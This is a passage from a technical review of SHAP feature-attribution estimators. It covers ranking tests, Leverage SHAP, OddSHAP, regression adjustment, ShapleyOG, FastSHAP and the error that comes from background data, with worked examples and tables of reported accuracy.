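|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 61 | 11 | 23 | 15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 221,114 | 6,883 | 59,230 | 34,336 |
| Kernel SHAP@k | 27,632 | 5,593 | 12,986 | 7,275 |
| Separate sampling | 397,607 | 10,501 | 95,641 | 53,460 |
| Separate sampling@k | 27,982 | 3,184 | 9,221 | 14,485 |

SHAP@k needed between 1.2 and 14.2 times fewer evaluations than the comparison methods. But the experiments filled in absent features from a single baseline row, so each coalition needed only one evaluation. With 11 features there are 2,048 coalitions, so computing the exact values would have taken fewer evaluations than any of the four methods used. With 15 features, it would have taken 32,768, fewer than either comparison method used. The savings are more impressive for the two larger models, where exact computation was infeasible.

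Running time doesn't depend only on the number of evaluations. On the UCI Credit data, separate sampling with SHAP@k used twice as many evaluations as the Kernel SHAP version but ran about ten times faster, because it computes averages instead of solving regressions.

The experiments measured how much computation was needed but did not check how often the returned features were correct. An error probability of one in a million would be very hard to check by repeated runs, and it relies on the normal approximation being accurate far out in the tails.

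### Testing whether a ranking is right

SHAP@k treats features within $\varepsilon$ of each other as interchangeable. Goldwasser and Hooker instead test the order of the features, using the estimated attributions and standard deviations from a finished run to report how many of the top ranks are reliable.

An ordinary significance test would be too lenient because the analyst chooses the leading feature after seeing the results. If two features are exactly tied, one will still come out ahead, and a one-sided test at the 5% level will wrongly confirm its lead 10% of the time. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore use a test that accounts for this selection. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, their test is equivalent to the ordinary one-sided test at half the error level. At the 5% level, the observed gap must then be at least 1.96 standard deviations of the difference, or about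 0.055 if the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.02.

If the top-ranked feature passes the test against every other feature, the procedure confirms its rank and tests the second-ranked feature against all those below it. It continues down the ranking until a test fails. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the confirmed ranks are correct. A variant confirms only which features are in the top $K$, not their order.

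Goldwasser and Hooker tested both procedures on neural networks for five datasets with 12 to 30 features, running each explanation 50 times with the shap library's default budget. They ranked features by the absolute size of their attributions and treated the most common ranking as correct. For Kernel SHAP, the highest error rate on any of the 30 inputs per dataset was 4% at $\alpha = 0.05$, 6% at 0.1 and 12% at 0.2.

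A run that confirms nothing counts as correct in these error rates, and many runs confirmed very little. On the German credit data, at the 5% level, the procedure could not confirm even the top feature for over a quarter of the inputs, and it typically confirmed only one rank. A bar chart of all 20 features would not show how few ranks were confirmed.

The test assumes that the errors of different features are independent, but in Kernel SHAP they are not. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a version that allows for correlation but found that it needs an assumption at least as doubtful. With 12 to 30 features, the average correlation is only about −0.09 to −0.03, which may be why the error rates stayed low. In a model with very few features, the test could be too lenient.

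### Sampling until the ranking is settled

When a comparison fails, the obvious response is to draw more samples and test again. For features sampled separately, with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ per sample, the number each needs is about

$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

In the running example, separating features 1 and 2, which are 10 apart, takes about 5 samples each. Separating features 2 and 3, which are 3 apart, takes about 42. With these sample sizes, the test would still fail about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a small margin, such as 10%.

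Testing repeatedly as samples accumulate raises the error rate, because each test is another chance for a random fluctuation to look significant. SHAP@k also has this problem, since it divides $\delta$ among the features but does not correct for checking the intervals after every new sample.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms for repeated testing. SPRT-SHAP uses Kernel SHAP with a sequential probability ratio test, which remains valid no matter how often the software checks the results. The test compares how likely the results are if the higher-ranked feature truly ranks higher with how likely they are if it doesn't, and stops when the ratio is high enough. StableSHAP samples features separately. When a comparison fails, it discards the samples for those two features and draws as many new ones as the formula above requires. Fresh samples make the tests independent, but each new attempt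 can still produce a false result, so independence alone does not keep the overall error rate at $\alpha$.

In experiments, StableSHAP's error rate reached but did not exceed the chosen limit of 10% or 20%. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but often failed to finish. These error rates cover only inputs for which the algorithm succeeded in at least 90% of its runs, so they exclude the hardest cases. At the 10% level, SPRT-SHAP could not reliably determine the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets, even with up to 50,000 coalitions per explanation, whereas StableSHAP could with up to 10,000 samples per feature.

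If two features have exactly equal values, no number of samples can establish their order. SHAP@k would still stop, because either feature is an acceptable answer. That is probably the more useful behaviour for listing the reasons for rejecting a loan.

### Importance across a whole dataset

Analysts also rank features by the average size of their attributions over many inputs. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove systematic error. If an estimator shrinks every attribution by 5%, the average squared attribution is nearly 10% too low, however many inputs the analyst includes. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) adds two correction terms that cancel the leading effect of such errors. The corrected average is approximately normal in large samples, so standard confidence intervals apply. These intervals describe a feature's importance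 over the population of inputs and don't measure the error in any single explanation.

### Intervals that include background error

If the background data stay fixed, all these intervals for single explanations account only for error from sampling coalitions. This is enough if the target is the Shapley value defined by the chosen background rows. If those rows are a sample from a larger background dataset, the interval can be narrow and still miss the Shapley value for the full dataset.

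In the first section's example with two background rows, the target values for features 1, 2 and 3 are 19.5, 3.5 and 5, but the row of zeros alone gives 17, 7 and 4. If an analyst used only that row and evaluated every coalition, a ranking test would confirm that feature 2 ranks above feature 3, although their order in the target is the reverse.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give a method that covers both sources of error. It draws background rows at random, estimates a separate set of Shapley values for each row, and averages them. With $m$ rows, the 95% interval for feature $i$ is

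$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's estimates across the rows. The estimates vary both because the rows differ and because each row uses only a sample of coalitions, so $s_i$ includes both effects.

Suppose the two rows in the example are equally common and the software draws one random ordering for each row it samples. Feature 2's estimates then have a variance of 44.75, of which 12.25 comes from the rows and 32.5 from the orderings. With 100 rows, the interval is about ±1.3 around the estimate. Using more orderings per row would reduce only the variance that comes from the orderings. With 10 rows, the standard error could not fall below 1.1 however many orderings the software used.

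The method works for any value function that averages over background rows drawn independently of the coalition. This excludes the conditional rule, because the rows it can use depend on which features are present. The analyst must also still choose the background distribution. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends hiring every man and no women. For a male applicant who is good at lifting, being male receives an attribution of 0.10 if the background rows come from the actual applicants and 0.50 if every combination of features is equally likely. Both values are exact, so a confidence interval around either one would not reflect the difference between them.

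## Estimators that reduce sampling error

Halving Kernel SHAP's typical error takes about four times as many sampled coalitions, so researchers have looked for ways to get more accuracy from each one. They have changed the regression weights, the choice of coalitions, and the function the regression fits. Several recent methods use the fact that half of the information in a value function doesn't affect the Shapley values.

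### The odd part of the value function

Any value function is the sum of two parts, which compare each coalition $S$ with its complement $\bar S$:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}$$

Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. For the running example, $v = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2 + 12z_1z_2z_3$, the parts are:

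| Coalition | none | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 28 |
| Odd part | −14 | 5 | −5 | −8 | 8 | 5 | −5 | 14 |
| Even part | 14 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

In the odd part, feature 1 adds 19 to the empty coalition, 13 to {2}, 13 to {3} and 19 to {2,3}. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(19) + \tfrac{1}{6}(13) + \tfrac{1}{6}(13) + \tfrac{1}{3}(19) = 17$$

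which is the same as for the whole value function. In the even part, feature 1 adds −9, 3, −3 and 9 to the same four coalitions, and the weighted average is zero. This cancellation happens in every model. In the even part, what a feature adds to a coalition is the exact opposite of what it adds to the coalition of all the remaining features, and the Shapley formula gives both contributions the same weight.

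*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain why evaluating coalitions in complementary pairs works so well. The values of a coalition and its complement determine the odd part exactly at that coalition. The paper proves that the regression on a paired sample splits into separate problems for the odd and even parts, and that only the odd problem affects the attributions.

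The split also explains why paired Kernel SHAP is exact for models with only two-way interactions. The odd part of $z_1z_2$ is $(z_1 + z_2 - 1)/2$, which a linear function fits perfectly. More generally, on a paired sample, a regression with interactions up to an odd order gives the same attributions as one that also includes the next even order. For example, adding all the two-way terms to a linear fit doesn't change the attributions, nor does adding four-way terms to a fit with interactions up to three-way.

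Paired sampling does not always beat unpaired sampling at the same budget, because $m$ evaluations provide only $m/2$ observations of the odd part. However, it beat unpaired sampling on every dataset that Fumagalli and colleagues tested with 10,000 evaluations.

### Correcting the regression weights

If Kernel SHAP draws the same coalition several times, the software has to evaluate it only once but multiplies its weight by the number of draws. These counts are random and add noise. Suppose a run on the example draws {1} and {2,3} twice each and the other four proper coalitions once each. The software has then evaluated every coalition, but the regression returns (17.8, 6.6, 3.6) instead of (17, 7, 4).

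Olsen and Jullum (2024) propose several remedies in *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP*. The simplest gives every sampled coalition the average count for its size, since the Shapley kernel weights coalitions of the same size equally. In the example, this restores the exact answer.

Ignoring the counts and using the kernel weights directly gives too little weight to the coalition sizes that the sample covers thinly. In the earlier example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200, the thinly sampled layers 3 to 7 should have 49% of the total weight, but they would get about 9%.

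The corrected weights solve this problem by dividing each coalition's kernel weight by its probability of entering the sample at all. If a single draw selects the coalition with probability $p$, and its complement with the same probability, then after $n$ random pairs this probability is

$$1 - (1-2p)^n$$

A coalition that is almost certain to be sampled keeps its kernel weight, but one with a 1% chance of being sampled gets 100 times its kernel weight, because it also represents about 99 similar coalitions that the sample missed.

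Olsen and Jullum's last strategy always includes the most important coalitions and uses corrected weights for the rest. They report significantly better accuracy for a given number of distinct coalitions, both in simulations and on real data, and say that their techniques also improve the shap library's version of Kernel SHAP. They measure accuracy against the number of distinct coalitions because they work mainly with the conditional rule for absent features, under which evaluating each coalition takes a lot of computation. In their simulations, they averaged 5,000 random draws to estimate the value of one coalition.

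### Leverage SHAP: drawing all coalition sizes equally often

Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel. That seems natural, because the kernel provides the weights in the regression, but Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that the choice is only a heuristic. Regression theory recommends sampling data points in proportion to their leverage, which measures how strongly a point can pull the fit towards itself. Computing leverage normally requires the whole dataset, and here that would mean a table with a row for every coalition. Musco and Witter found a formula that avoids this:

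$$\ell(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}}$$

The leverage scores of all coalitions of a given size sum to 1, so sampling in proportion to these scores makes every size from 1 to $d-1$ equally likely. Leverage SHAP draws coalitions this way and adjusts the regression weights so that the target stays the same. With 30 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of 1 or 29 features about 26% of the time and coalitions of 15 features 1.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% and 3.4% for Leverage SHAP.

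The method also samples coalitions in complementary pairs and never evaluates the same coalition twice. If there are fewer coalitions of a given size than the budget allots to that size, the method evaluates all of them.

Musco and Witter prove a guarantee for the squared error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\beta - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

if the budget is at least of order $d\log(d/\delta) + d/(\varepsilon\delta)$. The number $\gamma$ compares what a linear function fails to explain with what it explains beyond giving every feature an equal share. It is zero for an additive model and about 2.3 in the running example, where the linear fit is poor. In their experiments, the errors of all the regression methods did grow with $\gamma$.

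Leverage SHAP also does better in the analysis by Liu and colleagues. A sample of order $d\log^2 d$ is enough for the leading term of its error to dominate, compared with $d\log^4 d$ for Kernel SHAP. With 30 features, the sample sizes are about 350 and 4,000, again without the constant factors. They differ because Kernel SHAP seldom draws medium-sized coalitions, so each one it does draw has more influence on the fit.

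Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets with a budget of 10 evaluations per feature. They used boosted trees so that TreeSHAP could compute the exact values. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the exact attributions, so 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 10%. It omits the iris dataset because the budget covered all 16 of its coalitions.

| | Features | Kernel SHAP, random draws | Kernel SHAP, shap library | Leverage SHAP |
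|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0592 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Census income | 12 | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Independent (synthetic) | 60 | 0.0269 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| Correlated (synthetic) | 60 | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Leverage SHAP's error was between 1.4 and 12 times lower than that of the library's version of Kernel SHAP. But the library's error was 4 to 10 times lower than that of Kernel SHAP with independent random draws, so an improvement over Kernel SHAP means little unless readers know which version was used in the comparison. The budgets were also far below the library's default. For the census model, 10 evaluations per feature is 120 evaluations, while the default is 2,072.

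The even spread over sizes may not explain the whole improvement. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, Leverage SHAP would evaluate all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and about 195 in each of layers 2 to 7. The shap library evaluates a similar number in each of those layers, between 160 and 250. Some of the gain probably comes from details of the sampling. For example, the version Musco and Witter tested takes a fixed number of coalitions of each size, which removes one source of randomness. Their proof does not strictly cover this version, but they expect the guarantee to hold for it.

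### Subtracting an approximation

By the additivity axiom, the Shapley values of $v$ are the sum of those of any function $f$ and those of the difference $v - f$:

$$\phi(v) = \phi(f) + \phi(v-f)$$

If $f$ is simple enough that we can compute its Shapley values exactly, only the second term needs sampling. If $f$ is also close to $v$, the difference between them is small, and so is its sampling error. Statisticians call $f$ a control variate. Goldwasser and Hooker have also applied control variates to Shapley values.

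Suppose we know the first two terms of the running example and take $f = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2$, whose Shapley values are 13, 3 and 0. Subtracting $f$ leaves $12z_1z_2z_3$, which gives 12 to whichever feature arrives last in an ordering. Estimating this remainder from random orderings gives each feature a variance of 32 per ordering. Without the subtraction, the variance is 65 for features 1 and 2 and 32 for feature 3. The subtraction roughly halves the number of orderings needed for the first two features but doesn't help the third, because $f$ doesn't include $z_3$.

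In practice, the software has to learn $f$ from the sampled coalitions. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit either a linear function or boosted trees, both of which have Shapley values that are fast to compute. They estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, $v - f$, with a method that uses every evaluated coalition for every feature. Fumagalli and colleagues note that this method is equivalent to the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, but subtracting $f$ makes its error depend on the residuals $v(S) - f(S)$ instead of the raw coalition values.

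Regression methods already do this with a linear $f$. If the software fits the linear function and estimates the remainder from the same coalitions, the correction is zero and the result is exactly Leverage SHAP. Trees can reduce the error further because they can also capture interactions.

Trees also overfit the coalitions they are trained on, which makes the residuals on those coalitions misleadingly small. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, fit the trees to nine of them, compute the correction on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. This procedure, called cross-fitting, makes the estimate unbiased. Without it, the tree version was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error was typically 1.8 times larger.

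With 40 evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error over eight datasets was 0.00088 for the shap library's Kernel SHAP, 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP and 0.00014 for the tree version. The tree version's error was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's, but the improvement varied widely between datasets. For the four datasets with fewer than 30 features, Witter and colleagues used neural networks and computed exact Shapley values by enumerating every coalition. The tree version reduced the error on these datasets by factors of 1.2 to 90. For the four larger datasets, they used random forests and computed exact values with a tree algorithm, and the error fell by factors of 2.1 to about 390. With very few evaluations, there was too little data to fit the trees well, and the tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP.

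### Fitting interactions in the regression

PolySHAP, by Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression. If the regression includes every coalition, the extra terms don't change the resulting Shapley values. This is because the Shapley values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to $v$, and we get the same linear function if we first find the best approximation with interactions and then the best linear approximation to that. When only some coalitions are sampled, the extra terms reduce the error by shrinking the residuals that cause it.

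PolySHAP turns the fitted function into attributions by dividing each interaction's coefficient equally among the features involved. The three terms of the running example were divided the same way, using the additivity axiom.

The computation this approach requires grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 30 features has 435 possible two-way interactions and 4,060 three-way interactions, and one with 101 features has 166,650 three-way interactions. The time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms.

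Fumagalli and colleagues' odd estimator, OddSHAP, reduces the number of terms by fitting only the odd part. For this, it replaces products such as $z_1z_2$ with Fourier terms. The Fourier term for a group of features $T$ is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of them and −1 if it contains an odd number:

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

A term belongs to the odd part if $T$ has an odd number of members, and to the even part otherwise. If $\beta_T$ is the coefficient of the term for $T$, the Shapley values are

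$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

In the example, the single-feature terms have coefficients of −8, −3 and −1.5, and the three-way term has a coefficient of −1.5. Feature 1's Shapley value is therefore $-2(-8 - 0.5) = 17$. The value function has eight Fourier coefficients, but the constant and the three two-way terms don't enter the formula, so the regression can leave them out.

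OddSHAP evaluates complementary pairs of coalitions and fits boosted trees to the values. It uses the trees to find the odd interactions with the largest coefficients, then runs the regression on these and the single-feature terms. By default, it allows one term for every ten evaluations. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

The number of terms must be limited because the regression overfits the sample when it has too many. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 terms, the error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the seven datasets that Fumagalli and colleagues plot, but adding many more terms raised the error again.

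The comparison used 30 predictions from each of eight models, with roughly 100 evaluations per feature. It did not include ordinary Kernel SHAP, so the table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's. A value below 1 means the method had a lower error than Leverage SHAP.

| | Features | Model | Regression adjustment with trees | PolySHAP | OddSHAP | Fractional factorial |
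|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | neural network | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 21 |
| Images | 16 | neural network | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 15 |
| Real estate | 15 | boosted trees | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | boosted trees | 9.4 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic (IL60) | 60 | boosted trees | 0.37 | – | 0.06 | – |
| Synthetic (CG60) | 60 | boosted trees | 3.0 | – | 0.25 | – |
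| NHANES | 79 | boosted trees | 0.39 | – | 0.09 | – |
| Crime | 101 | boosted trees | 0.75 | – | 0.17 | – |

The fractional factorial method evaluates a fixed design of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. PolySHAP here includes interactions of up to three features. Using all of them for the breast cancer data would mean about 4,500 coefficients, but the budget was only 2,281 evaluations, which may be why PolySHAP did no better than Leverage SHAP there.

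Of the four methods, only OddSHAP improved on Leverage SHAP for every model, although regression adjustment was somewhat better than OddSHAP for both neural networks. On the breast cancer data, regression adjustment had over nine times the error of Leverage SHAP, whereas Witter and colleagues found it about three times more accurate on breast cancer data with a random forest. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the type of model and on how the software fits the approximating trees.

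### Choosing coalitions from the results so far

The methods described so far choose coalitions without looking at any values. Liu and colleagues improve on this with EASE, a method based on their formula for the leading error. EASE uses a fifth of the budget for a pilot sample, fits an approximation to it, and finds the coalition sizes where the approximation is poor. It then draws more coalitions of those sizes. On six real benchmarks with 16 to 101 players, EASE had the lowest error for most of the budgets they tried, up to 200 evaluations per player. The gains were largest where a linear approximation missed much of the variation.

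EASE still treats all coalitions of the same size alike. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses individual coalitions and updates the choice as results come in. It models the value function as a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of every coalition, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The process treats two coalitions as similar if they differ in few features. It also learns how much weight to give each feature in this comparison, so a difference in an influential feature counts for more.

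Because Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, the process also provides an estimate and an uncertainty for each attribution. ShapleyOG works as follows:

1. Evaluate the empty coalition, the full coalition and all the coalitions in layer 1.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the odd part of the values.
3. For each pair in a large random set of candidates, calculate how much information evaluating it would be expected to provide about the Shapley values.
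4. Evaluate the best pair, update the scores, and repeat until the budget runs out.

An earlier method, ShaplEIG, did much the same with the whole value function and refitted the process far more often. A run of 2,048 evaluations took up to 23 hours. ShapleyOG refits only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. This change, the restriction to the odd part and other savings made ShapleyOG 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average.

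Rundel and colleagues compared seven estimators, including Kernel SHAP, on 15 models with 13 to 111 features and budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations. They again measured error as the squared error relative to the squared size of the exact values. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget and needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, the next best method, for the same accuracy. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It ranked first in every run on the models with more than 20 features, but its average rank was about 3 on a 13-feature model of forest fires.

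Selecting the coalitions also takes time. For the larger models, it took less than a minute for 1,024 evaluations but about a quarter of an hour for 8,192. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG when each evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but at 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time. With 100 background rows, an evaluation takes 0.1 seconds even if each model run takes only one millisecond, provided the runs happen one after another.

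### Where the true values come from

All these comparisons need exact Shapley values. Researchers get them either by enumerating every coalition, which works for up to about 20 features, or by explaining a tree model. Neither method works for a neural network with 60 features. In the tests by Musco and Witter, Witter and colleagues, and Fumagalli and colleagues, every model with 30 or more features was a tree ensemble.

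Tests on tree models may overstate how well the newer methods perform. Several of these methods fit trees to the coalition values, which probably works best when the model itself consists of trees. The fractional factorial method's error was about 50 times lower than Leverage SHAP's for the breast cancer trees but 21 times higher for the neural network that classified film reviews. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this difference to interactions among five or more features, which were negligible in the trees but strong in the neural networks.

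The best available evidence for large neural networks therefore comes from small ones. OddSHAP's error was 1.7 and 2.7 times lower than Leverage SHAP's for the two neural networks in the table, and between 4 and about 670 times lower for the tree models. Gains for a large neural network are likely to be closer to those for the two small networks, but this extrapolates from inputs with 14 and 16 features.

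If neither method is available, researchers use a long run of some estimator as a reference. Liu and colleagues did this for a problem whose 50 players were US states that supplied training data. They ran an estimator called OFA for 200,000 evaluations, 20 times the largest budget they tested. But OFA is much less efficient than the best methods. On the larger datasets of Witter and colleagues, its squared error was nearly 190 times that of linear regression adjustment at the same budget. If the same were true for the US states, the reference would be less accurate than some of the estimates compared against it. Independent error in a reference adds about the same amount to every method's measured error, so on average it preserves the ranking of methods but makes the best ones look closer in accuracy than they are.

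### FastSHAP: learning to predict attributions

Sampling methods start again with every prediction. FastSHAP, from Jethani and colleagues, trains a neural network that takes an input and returns all its attributions at once. Exact Shapley values for training would be too expensive, so the method trains the network on Kernel SHAP's regression problem directly. It draws an input $x$ at random and a coalition $S$ from the Shapley kernel, and adjusts the network to reduce

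$$\Bigl[v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\hat\phi_i(x)\Bigr]^2$$

where $\hat\phi_i(x)$ is the network's output for feature $i$. If the attributions sum correctly, the network is flexible enough, and training finds the best solution with unlimited data, the outputs are the exact Shapley values.

FastSHAP corrects the sum by spreading any discrepancy equally over the features. In the running example, a network might return (19, 7, 5), which sums to 31 instead of 28. Subtracting 1 from each gives (18, 6, 4) and reduces the total squared error from 5 to 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step never moves the attributions further from the exact values. The step can't correct errors that leave the sum unchanged, such as the remaining +1 and −1.

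FastSHAP was tested on census, news and bankruptcy data with 12, 60 and 96 features, using long runs of Kernel SHAP as the reference. Ordinary Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations per prediction to match the FastSHAP network's accuracy. The shap library's default for these datasets is between 2,072 and 2,240 evaluations, so Kernel SHAP at its default setting should be at least as accurate as FastSHAP, though much slower. FastSHAP makes most sense when there are many predictions to explain, because the network only has to be trained once.

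A trained FastSHAP network gives the same attributions each time it is run on the same input. It still makes errors, and unlike sampling error, they do not shrink with more computing time per explanation. Training a second network from a different random start would probably give somewhat different attributions, and the differences would reveal some of the error that repeated runs do not show. A more direct check is to compare the network's attributions on a few inputs with those from a sampling method that uses many samples. These inputs should include unusual ones, because the network has learned from few similar examples and its errors there are likely to be larger.

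## Error from background data and from filling in absent features

A better estimator reduces the error from sampling coalitions, but it doesn't correct errors in the coalition values themselves. The software usually computes $v(S)$ from a sample of background rows, and a different sample would change the value of almost every coalition. If absent features must take values that are plausible given the known ones, the software must also estimate how the features depend on each other, which adds further error.

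### The attribution as an average over background rows

The marginal rule uses the same background rows for every coalition, whatever the known features are. With $m$ rows, the value function is therefore the average of $m$ simpler ones, each based on a single row $b$:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} v_b(S), \qquad v_b(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so the Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values:

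$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} \phi_i(v_b)$$

Sundararajan and Najmi define this kind of attribution directly as the expected attribution against a randomly drawn row. If $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s attribution across the rows of the full background, the standard error from using $m$ random rows has the same form as in Merrick and Taly's intervals:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\tau_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

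If the standard deviation across rows is 0.2, a sample of 100 rows gives a standard error of 0.02, and halving that error takes 400 rows. If the software draws $m$ rows without repeats from a full background of $M$ rows, the standard error is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-m/M}$. For 100 rows out of 1,000, this lowers it only from 0.02 to 0.019.

For the earlier model $f(x) = 10x_1 + 6x_1x_2 + 12x_1x_2x_3$ and an input of all ones, the target attributions are 19.5, 3.5 and 5 when the background rows (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equally common, as before. Attributions against single rows have standard deviations of 2.5, 3.5 and 1 around these values, so averaging over 100 random rows gives standard errors of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.1. A sample of only ten rows has a 17% chance of containing seven or more rows of zeros, which ranks feature 2 above feature 3, reversing their order in the target.

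### Why evaluating more coalitions does not help

Kernel SHAP uses the same sampled rows for every coalition. As it evaluates more coalitions, its estimate approaches the Shapley values for those rows, which differ from the Shapley values for the full background. With $n$ sampled coalitions, the variance of an attribution is roughly

$$\frac{\tau_i^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance per sampled coalition. Only the second term depends on $n$. When the budget covers every coalition, the second term is zero and, feature selection aside, all the remaining error comes from the background rows.

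Suppose the rows contribute a standard error of 0.02 and the coalitions 0.01, for a total of 0.0224. Doubling the number of coalitions lowers the total to 0.0212, while doubling the number of rows lowers it to 0.0173. Either change doubles the number of model runs.

For a fixed number of model runs, the total error is smallest when the two terms are equal. Halving the total error from there takes four times as many background rows and four times as many coalitions, or 16 times as many model runs. Permutation sampling needs only four times as many runs if it draws a new background row for each ordering, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm does, because every sample then reduces both terms.

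Runs that use the same saved background rows share the same background error, so an analyst has to redraw the rows or compare the attributions against individual rows to see how large the error is.

### Backgrounds of 100 to 1,000 rows

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a small neural network on intensive care records to predict which patients would die, and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds from the training data and computed explanations with DeepExplainer, the shap library's approximate method for neural networks. DeepExplainer doesn't sample coalitions, so the differences between explanations came from the background alone.

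| Background rows | Variance, summed over 21 features | Ranking overlap (Jaccard) | Ranking order (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,657 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 256 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

By the standard error formula, ten times as many background rows should cut the variance by a factor of 10. The total variance fell by a factor of 12.8, although the factor for single features ranged from 5 to 23. These variances are sums over all the explained admissions. For age, they correspond to a typical standard deviation per patient of about 0.11 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000, where the prediction is a probability between 0 and 1. The library's documentation suggests 100 random rows as an adequate background, which looks optimistic for this model.

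The two ranking scores compare pairs of rankings that order the features by importance over all the patients. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters. The Jaccard score measures how much the features in matching quarters overlap, and the BLEU score, borrowed from machine translation, measures whether the same features are next to each other in the same order. So even with 1,000 rows, the grouping into quarters was fairly stable but the exact order was not.

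Both scores were higher for the top and bottom quarters than for the middle two. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than the rest. Part of this pattern comes from the Jaccard score itself, because a feature can leave a middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one. The study also covers only one dataset and one model. They recommend using as many rows as computing time allows, and timing a trial run with 100 rows first, since running time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

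### Choosing the rows instead of drawing them at random

A sample of rows can represent the full background better if the software chooses the rows to balance each other. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, call their version of this idea "compress then explain". It uses kernel thinning, which selects a small set of real rows whose averages closely match those of the full dataset for a wide class of smooth functions. The largest remaining mismatch over that class is the maximum mean discrepancy. Baniecki and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the error in the coalition value $v(S)$ that is proportional to an estimate of this discrepancy.

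The bound doesn't indicate how much accuracy to expect in practice, so they measured it on neural networks for five tabular datasets. From a validation set of $n$ rows, they selected about $\sqrt{n}$, either at random or by kernel thinning, and repeated this 33 times. Their reference explanations used the whole validation set as background, cut down for the largest datasets to 20 times the size of the selected sample. The table gives the mean absolute error of Kernel SHAP on four of the datasets, scaled separately for each one, with the standard deviation over repetitions:

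| | Features | Random rows | Kernel thinning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records (COMPAS) | 7 | 10 ± 4 | 6 ± 2 | 40% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 23 ± 6 | 14 ± 3 | 39% |
| Synthetic (Gaussian) | 20 | 13 ± 2 | 8 ± 1 | 38% |
| HELOC | 23 | 67 ± 15 | 41 ± 7 | 39% |

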